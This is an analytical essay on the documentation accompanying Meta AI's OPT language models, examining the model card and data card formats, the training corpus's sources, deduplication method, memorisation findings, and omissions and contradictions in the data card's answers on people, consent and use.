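# The OPT Model Card and Data Card: Contents, Format and Stated Limitations

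## The OPT release and the two documentation formats

OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformers) is a family of language models that Meta AI announced on 3 May 2022. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and researchers usually give its size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The OPT models range from 125 million parameters to 175 billion in OPT-175B, which is the same size as the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In *OPT*, the technical report on the models, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write that they built the family to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance. At the time, outsiders could use the biggest models only through paid interfaces and could not examine the models themselves.

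That technical report documents the release in two appendices, a data card for the text used to train the models and a model card for OPT-175B. Both follow formats that other researchers first circulated in 2018.

### The models and who could get them

Zhang and colleagues mostly followed the GPT-3 paper's architecture and training settings, partly for transparency and partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. They then tested the models on 16 standard language tasks. With no worked examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, both families' results varied erratically as model size increased. With one or more examples in the prompt, the two families performed similarly on average according to the body of the technical report, but the caption to the chart of those averages says OPT lagged behind. "Comparable to GPT-3" is a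 fair short description, but it refers to an average over tasks that differ a good deal.

Access to the OPT models depended on their size. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (3 May 2022), Meta AI announced that seven models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters were available for download and that one with 66 billion would follow soon. According to Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available*, that model was released on 23 June as eight files of about 15 gigabytes each, which anyone could download without requesting access. These models were open only in that sense, since the same noncommercial licence covered every size.

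Meta AI offered OPT-175B by application to academic researchers, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. According to its *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (26 July 2022), more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access, and the company had granted it to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. Staff reviewed each request by hand. They gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from an institutional email address and described their plans in detail, which must have favoured established researchers over newcomers.

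### Pretraining

All of these models are produced by pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The developers first assemble a corpus, a large collection of documents, which for OPT includes books, news, web pages and Reddit discussions. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,272 entries for OPT). The model then reads sequences of 2,048 tokens and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the actual next token was given probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this on batch after batch. Zhang and colleagues planned OPT's training schedule over 300 billion tokens, using a corpus of roughly 180 billion, so a run of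 that length goes over much of the text more than once. No label marks a passage as true, false or abusive. Learning any regularity in the corpus can lower the penalty, so a reader of a model's documentation would want to know about the text as well as the model.

### The model card

By 2018 researchers had repeatedly found, usually after deployment, that commercial systems failed particular groups of people. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Documentation at the time gave buyers little chance of anticipating such failures. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a one- to two-page record with nine sections.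 The paper demonstrated the idea on two models, one of which detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What belongs in it | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users; out-of-scope uses | Cartoon smiles on photos, details for blind users, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotion |
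| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may change performance | Age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting also relevant, but no public smile dataset records them |
| Metrics | Performance measures, thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
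| Training data | The same detail where possible, otherwise a minimum | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, harms, mitigations | Faces of public figures only; no new information inferred |
| Caveats and recommendations | Concerns that fit nowhere else | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes |

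An out-of-scope use is one that the developer does not offer the model for. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys, and they wanted the entry to be specific. Their sample wording, for instance, excludes texts shorter than 100 tokens.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly asks developers to break performance down by group, because an overall figure can look fine while one group bears most of the errors. The smile detector's four overall error rates all lie between 0.04 and 0.14, but when the model labels an older man as smiling, it is wrong much more often than for other groups. It also misses more of the real smiles of men as a whole. The paper concludes that the detector suits an app that picks out fun moments, where finding smiles matters more than confirming their absence, and that extra training images of older men might reduce the differences between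 groups.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also calls for results on combinations of groups, citing a failed 1976 lawsuit. Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so Black women were excluded from both jobs, which separate counts by sex and race could not reveal.

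The model card format suits a classifier, whose errors are easy to count, better than a model that writes open-ended text. Mitchell and colleagues say it can document any trained model, though, and for translation systems they suggest comparing quality scores across demographic groups. They call the sections neither complete nor exhaustive, let developers tailor them, and accept that a company may have to withhold details of its training data. A developer may therefore omit a section, but a card without results by group lacks what they wanted most. They warn that a card is only as good as the integrity of its writer, and they did not expect any near-term standard to be strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They recommend outside audits and adversarial testing alongside model cards.

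### The datasheet

The companion format, the datasheet, documents datasets. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowing the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet is meant to give potential users enough information to choose a dataset well, and to make its creators stop and think about what they are doing. Gebru and colleagues oppose generating datasheets automatically because it would remove that reflection.

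A datasheet consists of written answers to a list of questions, in seven groups that follow a dataset through its life:

- **Motivation:** why the creators made the dataset, who they are, who paid.
- **Composition:** what a single item is, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, what errors and duplicates remain, whether any of it is confidential or offensive.
- **Collection process:** how, when and by whom, and whether the people concerned knew and agreed.
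- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the creators changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data.
- **Uses:** what people have done with the dataset, what else they could do, and what they should not do.
- **Distribution:** who will get it, under what licence, and with what restrictions from third parties.
- **Maintenance:** who looks after it, and what happens to corrections and old versions.

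Gebru and colleagues refined the list of questions over about two years. They tried it on two well-known datasets, one of faces and one of film reviews, and then gave it to product teams at two large American technology companies. An early version put legal and ethical questions in a separate section, but teams were more likely to answer them once the authors spread them through the other sections. Lawyers advised against asking outright whether a dataset complied with regulations, so the authors asked factual questions from which a reader could work it out.

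They also reworded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. Many still begin as yes/no questions but then ask for details. For example, the question about errors, noise and redundancies continues "If so, please provide a description." This works well when a dataset's creator answers yes, but a creator who answers no can usually stop there without explaining how they checked.

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge limits to what a datasheet can do. In a draft that preceded the final 2021 version of their paper, they wrote that they did not regard the questions as fixed and that no single approach would suit every team. The final version omits both statements but still says that the questions are not prescriptive and that creators should skip those that do not apply. It also says that datasheets are not a complete solution to bias or harm, because nobody can foresee every use of a dataset and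 finding bias often takes demographic information that the creators do not have. The draft is more direct about a problem that matters for language models. Many datasets come from websites or social media, and whoever assembles them has no way to ask the original writers for consent or for facts about themselves.

### The two documents in the OPT report

Zhang and colleagues put the data document in Appendix C and the model card in Appendix D, after the list of who did what and before a set of sample outputs. Appendix C is headed "Datasheet", but its opening sentence calls it "a data card", as does the model card. Gebru and colleagues use "data card" for a lightweight version of a datasheet, with a Google image dataset as their example. OPT's document is structured more like a full datasheet. It has all seven groups of questions and prints the questions in full above the answers, though it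 leaves a few out.

Zhang and colleagues cite the 2021 version of the datasheet paper, but the questions in their data card follow the wording of an earlier draft, down to a missing question mark after a list of possible harms. One somewhat important difference is that the draft contains a separate question, "Does the dataset relate to people?", and lets a creator who answers no skip the questions that follow. The final version turns this question into an instruction and adds advice to read it broadly, so that any dataset of text written by people counts as relating to people.

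The official model card is Appendix D, which cites Mitchell and colleagues and condenses their nine sections under three headings. Hugging Face, a widely used model-hosting site, has a different card on its download page for the 66-billion-parameter OPT model. Hugging Face staff wrote that card and refer readers to Appendix D in it. The page was still up in August 2026, with 3,829 downloads in the preceding month, so many people probably see the unofficial card first.

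The technical report's section on considerations for release gives Meta AI's general reasons for disclosure but doesn't mention the cards by name. Zhang and colleagues say they are following recommendations from the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies and other organisations, and from NIST, the American standards institute. They want to be accountable for how they developed OPT-175B, and they argue that people can understand the risks of such models before wide deployment only if developers are more open. They also want to show the improvised decisions that papers normally omit. They share the weights so that others can avoid the emissions from repeating the work. They estimate that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about double with trial runs and downtime, compared with an estimate of 500 tons for GPT-3.

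In the same section, Zhang and colleagues promise disclosure of "all of the details involved in training" through a logbook, the code and the weights. The corpus is not on that list, and Meta AI did not distribute it, so outsiders depend on the data card and a few paragraphs in the body of the technical report for information about the training text. Zhang and colleagues discuss the two kinds of document together only in their section on limitations. There they write that the training data deserves more scrutiny "despite including data sheets and model cards", and they call for better description of the data and clearer criteria for selecting it.

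## The training text: sources, processing and deduplication

OPT's pretraining corpus combines five existing datasets, which Zhang and colleagues list in the data card. The book, story and news collections come from the training data of RoBERTa, an earlier language model, though OPT uses a newer version of the news collection.

| Source | Contents |
|---|---|
| BookCorpus | More than 10,000 unpublished books, by the data card's count |
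| CC-Stories | Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, filtered to resemble the story-like style of Winograd schemas (short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) |
| CCNewsV2 | English news articles crawled between September 2016 and September 2021 |
| The Pile, eight of its 22 parts | Pile-CC, OpenWebText2, USPTO, Project Gutenberg, OpenSubtitles, Wikipedia, DM Mathematics, HackerNews |
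| PushShift.io Reddit | Discussion threads from Reddit |

Together the sources contain about 180 billion tokens, or 800 GB of text. Zhang and colleagues held out roughly 200 MB as a validation set to measure how well the models predict text outside their training data. They sampled it at random, in proportion to the size of each source.

Neither the data card nor the body of the technical report gives the size of each source in OPT's training text. The closest hint is a remark in the report's bias tests that Reddit is "a primary data source". EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, assembled the Pile in 2020 for training language models. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of every part, which narrows down the OPT sizes a little. The group deliberately repeated the parts it considered better, so one pass over the Pile goes through Wikipedia three times.

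| Part of the Pile in OPT | Contents | Size of one copy (GiB) | Copies in the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | Web pages from Common Crawl | 227.1 | 1 |
| OpenWebText2 | Web pages that Reddit users linked to, up to April 2020 | 62.8 | 2 |
| USPTO | Background sections of American patents | 22.9 | 2 |
| OpenSubtitles | Film and television subtitles | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| Project Gutenberg | Books from before 1919 | 10.9 | 2.5 |
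| DM Mathematics | Mathematics problems | 7.8 | 2 |
| Wikipedia | English Wikipedia, March 2020 | 6.4 | 3 |
| HackerNews | Comment threads, mostly on computing and start-ups | 3.9 | 2 |

One copy of each Pile component used in OPT adds up to about 355 GiB, or 381 GB. If Zhang and colleagues' deduplication removed the Pile's deliberate repeats, these components make up at most 48% of OPT's corpus. BookCorpus has fewer than a billion words and can't account for much more than 1%. That leaves about half the corpus for news, CC-Stories and Reddit, but no published source shows how much each contributes.

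### Selection and cleaning

Zhang and colleagues left out 14 parts of the Pile, including computer code, biomedical papers, court opinions and the energy company Enron's emails. Some of these parts made training less stable, tending to cause spikes in the gradient norm in trials with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The gradient norm measures how steeply the model's error on a batch of text changes as its parameters change. Zhang and colleagues say the other parts were "otherwise deemed unsuitable", but not which parts those were or what was wrong with them. Neither reason appears in the data card.

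Reddit threads needed more processing because they branch. A post can have several replies, each with its own replies, but a language model needs text in a single sequence. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread. For example, if a post has ten direct replies and one of them starts an exchange of six further comments, the resulting document keeps that reply and the six comments after it and drops the other nine replies, regardless of their popularity.

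This rule cut the Reddit data by about 66%. It avoids repeating the opening comments for every branch, but it must also favour long back-and-forth exchanges, presumably including arguments, over threads where many people each answer once. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether "longest" means the most comments or the most words. They describe the rule only in the body of the technical report. In the data card, they answer the question about whether the dataset is a sample by describing how they filtered CC-Stories and saying that the rest was "reformatted, and deduplicated".

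The data card gives slightly more detail on cleaning than the body of the paper. In the card, Zhang and colleagues mention "standard cleaning" and give two examples of text they removed, the heading "Chapter One" and a Project Gutenberg notice. In the body, they say they also tidied the whitespace in the Pile's parts. They describe the language of the whole corpus only in the body, as mostly English with a small amount of non-English text from Common Crawl. Some of the non-English text may also have come from OpenWebText2, which Gao and colleagues describe as multilingual.

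*Dolma* (2024), the paper on a later open corpus of three trillion tokens, summarizes OPT's data documentation and notes that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss whether they filtered the text for personal information, toxicity or quality, or whether they removed test questions from it. They did make one spot check for test material. OPT-175B had done surprisingly well on ConvAI2, a dialogue test, so they searched the corpus for the test's first conversation and found no overlap.

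### Deduplication

Zhang and colleagues removed near-identical documents across all five sources. Their method, MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, starts by cutting each document into overlapping runs of words or characters, called shingles. The Jaccard similarity of documents A and B is the number of distinct shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

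Identical documents score 1 and documents with no shingle in common score 0. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at .95 or above.

"OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models" gives no shingle length, so this example assumes five-word shingles. A 1,000-word document has 996 of them, and changing one word alters the five that contain it. A copy with five scattered changes loses 25 shingles and gains 25 new ones. The two documents then share 971 of 1,021 shingles, for a score of about .951, which is above the .95 threshold, so the program removes one of them. With six changes the score is 966/1,026, or about .942, and both stay.

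The missing shingle length strongly affects which documents count as duplicates. With three-word shingles, a copy of a 1,000-word text could have eight scattered word changes and still count as a duplicate, while with ten-word shingles the limit would be two. Added text can also keep a copy from being removed. If one website prints a 1,000-word news story and another prints the same story with 60 extra words at the end, the pair scores about .943 with five-word shingles, so both versions stay in the corpus. A threshold of .95 catches nearly exact copies but misses most adapted ones.

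Computing this score for every pair in a corpus of this size would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function assigns each shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the lowest number in each document. Two documents get the same lowest number when the lowest-numbered shingle across the two appears in both, which happens with probability J. The program repeats this with, for example, 128 hash functions to give each document a signature of 128 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates J.

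Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing all the signatures. It divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares only documents that agree on at least one whole band. The probability that a pair meets this condition is

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With four bands of 32 numbers (again an illustration), identical documents always become a candidate pair, and documents with a similarity of .80 do so about 0.3% of the time. Near the threshold, the result depends much more on chance. The copy with five changes would be paired with the original 59% of the time, and the copy with six changes 47% of the time. A program can check the candidates more exactly afterwards, but it can't recover pairs that were never selected. More bands, or shorter ones, would miss fewer duplicates but require more comparisons. Zhang and colleagues don't report the signature length, the bands or any later check,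 so the .95 threshold alone doesn't determine which documents they removed.

Zhang and colleagues give the threshold and the method only in the body of the technical report. They also warn there, but not in the data card, that the Pile was "particularly full of duplicate documents", and advise other researchers to deduplicate it further. In the data card, they answer the question about redundancies by mentioning only "naturally occurring duplication from potential overlaps between the datasets". They may have meant the corpus after deduplication, but someone who read only the data card would not learn that one of the five sources had a serious duplication problem of its own.

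### Passes over the corpus

Training itself also repeated text. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) reports that all sizes of OPT trained on the same data for the scheduled 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique. The models therefore made about 1.67 passes over the data on average (300/180). Several of the researchers worked at Meta AI, and the team obtained intermediate versions of six OPT models, including OPT-175B, from the developers.

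A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens require about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. At the top speed that Zhang and colleagues report (147 trillion operations per second per processor), Meta AI's 992 processors would take 25 days. Hugging Face's card says training took about 33 days. One pass over 180 billion tokens would have taken 15 days at that top speed.

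An average of 1.67 passes probably did not harm the model's quality. In experiments for *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters predicted Common Crawl text best after four or six passes, and better after 12 passes than after one. But those models had 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, while OPT-175B had about one and is more than a hundred times larger, so the comparison is rough.

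### Audits of the sources

Before Meta AI released OPT, other researchers had examined two of its five sources. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus years after its creation. They obtained the files through a security hole in the original researchers' website, then reported the hole. The word and sentence counts matched the published figures exactly, so the files were probably the original dataset or something very close to it.

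BookCorpus supposedly contains 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 unique ones. They looked for repeated file names, then compared the files' contents and found that nearly all the suspected copies were identical. They found that 2,930 books appeared more than once, including six that appeared five times, and that 98 files were empty. The original researchers had collected only books of more than 20,000 words, yet 655 files were shorter than that, which suggests that many had lost part of their text. Romance made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of the books listed on Smashwords, the self-publishing site where the collection's books came from.

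The data card's "more than 10K unpublished books" is therefore wrong on the number, and "unpublished" is an odd description of books that their authors had published online. Zhang and colleagues may have removed the copies when they deduplicated the text, but this depends on which form of BookCorpus they used. One form had a file for each book, and the other had all the sentences in two files. In the second form, a program that compares whole documents would have no separate books to compare. The technical report doesn't specify which form they used.

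In EleutherAI's *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) answer many of the questions separately for each of the Pile's 22 parts, and often say that they don't know. For example, they don't know how old the subtitles are, or how well any part represents the larger body of text it came from. They also describe DM Mathematics as the output of a program at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which doesn't quite fit the OPT data card's "emphasis on human-generated text". This has little practical effect because DM Mathematics is a small part of the corpus.

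The answer on redundancies begins with the text that EleutherAI repeated deliberately to give Wikipedia and old books extra weight. If Zhang and colleagues downloaded the finished Pile, about 27% of the text in the eight parts they used consisted of these intentional copies. Exact copies have a similarity of 1, so deduplication would have removed them and the extra weight they provided.

The Pile's intentional copies may explain much of the warning about duplicates. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), near-deduplication reduces the Pile from 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, a loss of 31%. Intentional copies make up 34% of the Pile by bytes, so they could account for nearly all of that loss. Gao and colleagues had also deduplicated Pile-CC and OpenWebText2 individually, at a similarity threshold of about 0.5, which catches much looser copies than .95 does. They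 didn't deduplicate the Pile as a whole, so a web page could still appear in both parts.

### Memorisation

Duplicates matter partly because a model tends to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, and may then reproduce someone's words or personal details. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They count a passage as extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the text that precedes it in the training data, always choosing the most likely next token. They tested passages of 50 tokens, roughly 25 words.

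Carlini and colleagues mainly studied EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, which trained on the Pile. They chose about 500,000 sequences so that some occurred only a few times in the Pile and others hundreds of times. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages extracted, and frequently repeated text was also easier to extract. To check that the models weren't just guessing well, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

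They then tested the OPT models with 100-token prompts, stopping at 66 billion parameters because they could not get access to OPT-175B. Memorisation again rose with size, but the effect was orders of magnitude smaller. OPT-66B reproduced a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has only 125 million parameters.

This may be a success for Meta AI's processing. Carlini and colleagues offer two explanations, that careful curation and training reduce memorisation or that even slight changes in the data alter what a model memorises, but they could not decide between them without OPT's corpus. The second explanation deserves a good deal of weight, because OPT never trained on the parts of the Pile that Zhang and colleagues left out, which make up 61% of it, counting repeats. The passages that every GPT-Neo model had memorised were mostly code snippets and boilerplate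 such as software licences, and GitHub, the main source of code in the Pile, was among the parts left out. If the test passages came from the whole Pile, OPT would score low on many of them because it had not trained on them.

For better evidence about deduplication, Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models in the same paper, trained on a collection of web pages before and after deduplication. Removing exact repeats of 50-token strings cut the share of passages memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% among those that originally occurred fewer than 35 times. Deduplication didn't help with passages repeated more than about 100 times, probably because no practical method finds every copy.

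OPT's whole-document method has a gap of this kind, since it would keep a paragraph that recurs in thousands of otherwise different documents. It would also keep some pages made from a template. In the Pile, Carlini and colleagues found a surprising number of slightly different pages about hiring rubbish skips. If two such 1,000-word pages differed only in the town's name, which appeared in six scattered places, they would score .942 in the example above and both would stay.

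Near-copies that score below .95 can also end up in both the training and validation sets, which would make the models look slightly better at predicting new text than they are. Gao and colleagues warn of the same problem in the Pile's test data.

### Could anyone rebuild the corpus?

In the data card, Zhang and colleagues describe the corpus as a union of publicly available datasets and write that the raw versions are available "in their respective locations". This was already untrue for BookCorpus. A year earlier, Bandy and Vincent had found no official public version, and the original web page directed visitors to Smashwords to collect their own copy. A new collection would not match the old one, because 406 of the 2,680 books that Bandy and Vincent could trace in the site's listings were no longer free. A public replacement, BookCorpusOpen, has 17,868 books and a different mix of genres.

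*Amplifying Training Data Exposure through Fine-Tuning with Pseudo-Labeled Memberships* (2024) describes an attempt to reassemble OPT's training data to study how much of it the models reveal. The researchers assembled ten datasets: a version of BookCorpus, the eight parts of the Pile and the Reddit data. They left out CC-Stories, which was no longer available in its original form, and CCNewsV2, which was too large for them to handle. They also did not deduplicate the data.

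In 2024 an outsider could gather a rough approximation of the corpus, with two of the five sources missing. It is uncertain whether the Reddit, Pile and news files are all still obtainable in 2026. Even if they are, an exact reconstruction looks infeasible, because it would require the original CC-Stories and BookCorpus files, the deduplication settings and the exact selection of Reddit threads. Meta AI has not published the settings or the thread selection in either the data card or the technical report.

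## The data card's answers on people, rights and use

Gebru and colleagues wrote their questions mainly for people who create or use datasets, but thought datasheets could also be valuable to people whose data is in a dataset. For OPT, those people include Reddit users, self-published novelists, journalists and the people journalists write about. These groups can learn very little from the data card, partly because Zhang and colleagues gave two incompatible answers to the same question.

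### People in the corpus

The draft format that OPT's data card follows includes the question "Does the dataset relate to people?" under both composition and collection. Under composition, Zhang and colleagues answer that some documents do, such as news articles and Wikipedia, but under collection they answer "No."

The "No" let Zhang and colleagues skip the rest of the group, but they printed the questions anyway and answered four of the five with "N/A". After a "Yes", the format would have called for them to explain:

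- whether they collected the data directly from the individuals or obtained it elsewhere, for example from websites
- whether anyone notified those individuals, with the exact wording of the notice
- whether the individuals consented, again with the exact wording
- whether people who had consented could later withdraw
- whether anyone had analysed how the dataset and its use might affect them

Most of these answers would have been short. The text came from existing collections, and nothing in the technical report suggests that Meta AI contacted the people who wrote it. If nobody asked for their consent, "N/A" would be the right answer to the question about withdrawing consent, because there was none to withdraw. But "N/A" makes the questions about notice and consent look irrelevant, when the accurate answer was probably "No".

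Zhang and colleagues did answer the last question, by pointing to their toxicity and bias tests. But Gebru and colleagues had asked about effects on the people in the data, and gave a data protection impact analysis as an example. The toxicity and bias tests measure how the finished model behaves, such as whether it continues a prompt with toxic language, and a model could pass every toxicity test but still reproduce someone's home address.

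The format doesn't limit data about people to data gathered from them directly, as in a survey, since it suggests "from websites" as an answer to the question about where the data came from. Perhaps Meta AI answered "No" because it interpreted the question that narrowly. The answer under composition is also too narrow if the question is interpreted broadly, as in the 2021 version, where a Reddit comment about graphics cards counts as well as a politician's biography. Nearly the whole corpus then qualifies, and the obvious exception is the computer-generated problems in DM Mathematics.

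Gebru and colleagues give fuller answers in a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs taken from online news. They answer "Yes" to the question of whether the dataset relates to people and explain that each image is labeled with the name of the person in it. The dataset's original creators had no figures on demographic groups, so Gebru and colleagues take them from a later study, which found that 77.5% of the subjects were male and 83.5% were white. Zhang and colleagues answer the same question about groups by writing only that the OPT dataset doesn't explicitly identify any.

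### The six missing questions

The draft format has 52 questions, not counting the "Any other comments?" at the end of each group. OPT's data card includes 46 of them, and 12 of its answers begin with "N/A". The six missing questions are in both the draft and the 2021 version, so the difference in wording between versions doesn't explain their absence.

Other researchers at Meta AI had already answered all six questions for a different dataset. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2021) includes a data card for XGLM, a family of models with up to 7.5 billion parameters trained on text in 30 languages.

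| Question missing from OPT's card | Answer in XGLM's card |
|---|---|
| Does the dataset contain confidential data, such as private communications? | No, because all of it comes from Common Crawl |
| Is it possible to identify individuals? | Yes, for example by name or Twitter account; a search for personal information found no highly sensitive items such as US social security numbers or login credentials |
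| Does it contain sensitive data, such as health, religion, political opinions or criminal history? | Possibly, in a very small share of documents; the team removed documents containing words on a list of profanity, hate speech and slang |
| Did anyone conduct an ethical review? | No |
| Is the processing software available? | No, it is proprietary |
| Have third parties imposed copyright or other restrictions on the data? | No |

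Some of XGLM's answers are poor. A filter for swear words won't find someone's diagnosis or religion. A page in Common Crawl could still be a leaked document, since its inclusion shows only that a crawler could reach it. The "No" on third-party restrictions is hard to believe for 1.74 billion documents from the web, where writers and publishers usually hold copyright. Still, readers can see and dispute these answers, and the one on identifying individuals reports an actual check. Zhang and colleagues report no search for personal information in OPT's corpus.

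Lin and colleagues also gave fuller answers to some questions that both cards include. On errors, they disclose that they lost 10% of their Russian sample during an internal transfer. On dates, they say that the text comes from 68 Common Crawl snapshots between summer 2013 and spring 2020, and warn that it contains little about recent events such as COVID-19. Zhang and colleagues give dates for only one of OPT's five sources, the news collection.

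### Signs that OPT's card was an adaptation

Lin and colleagues included XGLM's card in the first version of their paper in December 2021, about five months before the OPT release. Thirteen of the OPT report's 19 authors also worked on XGLM.

The OPT and XGLM cards give the same two contradictory answers about people, word for word. They also share a sentence saying that machines mined, filtered and sampled the data. Both cut the same part of the question about whether the dataset is self-contained, where Gebru and colleagues ask about licences and fees on outside resources. Zhang and colleagues therefore very likely started from XGLM's card, which would also explain why they cite the 2021 version of the datasheet paper but use the questions from the draft.

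If so, the contradictory answers were probably left over from XGLM rather than written with OPT's corpus in mind, and someone removed six questions from a card that already had answers to them. No published source explains why. Some of the answers would have needed new work, because the search for personal information covered different text and several of OPT's sources, including BookCorpus and Reddit, were not part of Common Crawl. Deleting the questions would have been quicker than repeating the checks, but legal advice or carelessness could also be the reason.

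Judging by the wording, the answer on future harms seems to have the same origin. Gebru and colleagues ask whether anything about a dataset's composition or processing could lead to harms such as stereotyping, and what a user could do about them. Zhang and colleagues reply that the pipeline "paves a way for building a scalable infrastructure for mining datasets". Lin and colleagues reply almost identically, adding a few words about training large models.

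This doesn't answer the question in either card, but it at least describes XGLM. Lin and colleagues built a pipeline to extract text in 134 languages from Common Crawl, and they write elsewhere in their card that the dataset "paves a way for mining 200+ languages". Zhang and colleagues mostly combined text that others had already collected.

Zhang and colleagues give a much better answer in their paper's section on bias tests than in the data card. There they cite earlier research showing that the Reddit collection contains more stereotypes and discriminatory text than sources such as Wikipedia. They suggest this is why OPT-175B showed more stereotypical bias than GPT-3 in most categories of one test. They also suspect that unmoderated social media text made the model more likely to produce toxic language, and advise future users to add safeguards or, where appropriate, not use the model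 at all.

That covers everything in the question: a feature of the data, a likely harm and something a user could do. The data card's nearest equivalent is a warning, under a different question, that the Common Crawl and Reddit text "could contain" offensive sentences. In the body of the report, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues refer to a "significant presence of unmoderated social media discussions".

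### Whether the format allows these omissions

The card has a reasonable defence. Gebru and colleagues let creators leave out questions that don't apply. Meta AI took most of its text from collections that other people had made, and contacting every Reddit user whose comments were in them would have been impractical.

This is a decent excuse for not obtaining consent, but it doesn't justify "N/A". Zhang and colleagues could have said in one sentence that they had no practical way to notify anyone. Gebru and colleagues recommend answering as many questions as possible, and in their own sample datasheet for a set of film reviews they sometimes wrote that they didn't know the answer. EleutherAI made similar admissions in its datasheet for the Pile.

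The defence is weaker still for the six missing questions, since all of them apply to OPT's corpus. News stories and Wikipedia articles identify people by name, and Reddit users discuss their health, religion and politics. Zhang and colleagues could have answered the questions about ethical review and processing software with a simple yes or no. On confidentiality, they could have reassured readers that they had left Enron's emails out of the corpus.

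Gebru and colleagues designed some of the composition questions to elicit information about compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They include the questions about confidentiality, identifiable individuals and sensitive data. Without them, a lawyer or regulator would struggle to learn much about privacy from the card.

The omission of the question about third-party restrictions is the most debatable, because the question concerns distribution and Meta AI didn't distribute the corpus. But Gebru and colleagues want creators to answer the distribution questions before sharing a dataset, even within their own organisation. Zhang and colleagues also kept the neighbouring questions on licences and export controls and marked them "N/A", so they weren't leaving out every question that seemed irrelevant.

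Copyright matters to readers of the card because Zhang and colleagues direct them to the original locations of the five sources without warning that some BookCorpus authors now charge for their books.

### Use, distribution and maintenance

Zhang and colleagues write that they used the dataset to pretrain OPT and that others could use it to pretrain language models. Asked whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for, they answer, "None that we are currently aware of." However, in the model card in the next appendix, they rule out production use of OPT.

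The two statements are compatible, since a dataset can suit purposes that a particular model does not. Researchers could use Reddit arguments to study abuse, for example. But pretraining is the only use that Zhang and colleagues mention, and they partly attribute the model's toxicity to the data. After testing OPT-175B in conversation, they concluded that future dialogue experiments should include further training on carefully selected conversations to make the model safer. A natural answer would have been to warn against building a chatbot from this corpus alone.

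The answer on distribution to third parties is "Not at this time", and the answers on method, date, licence and export controls are all "N/A", which is consistent. Keeping the corpus private avoids spreading people's personal details further, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the card leaves out.

In the maintenance section, Zhang and colleagues write that Meta AI maintains the dataset and has no current plan to update it, and that outsiders have no way to contribute. They answer "N/A" to the questions about errata, older versions and limits on how long Meta AI may keep people's data. For a contact, they refer readers to the main document, which gives email addresses for three authors.

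Gebru and colleagues count deletions as updates, along with corrections and additions. A Reddit user who wanted Meta AI to remove a comment would therefore learn from the card only that no update was planned, and would have to email a researcher. Even if Meta AI removed the comment, the released models would not change, because removing text from a corpus doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

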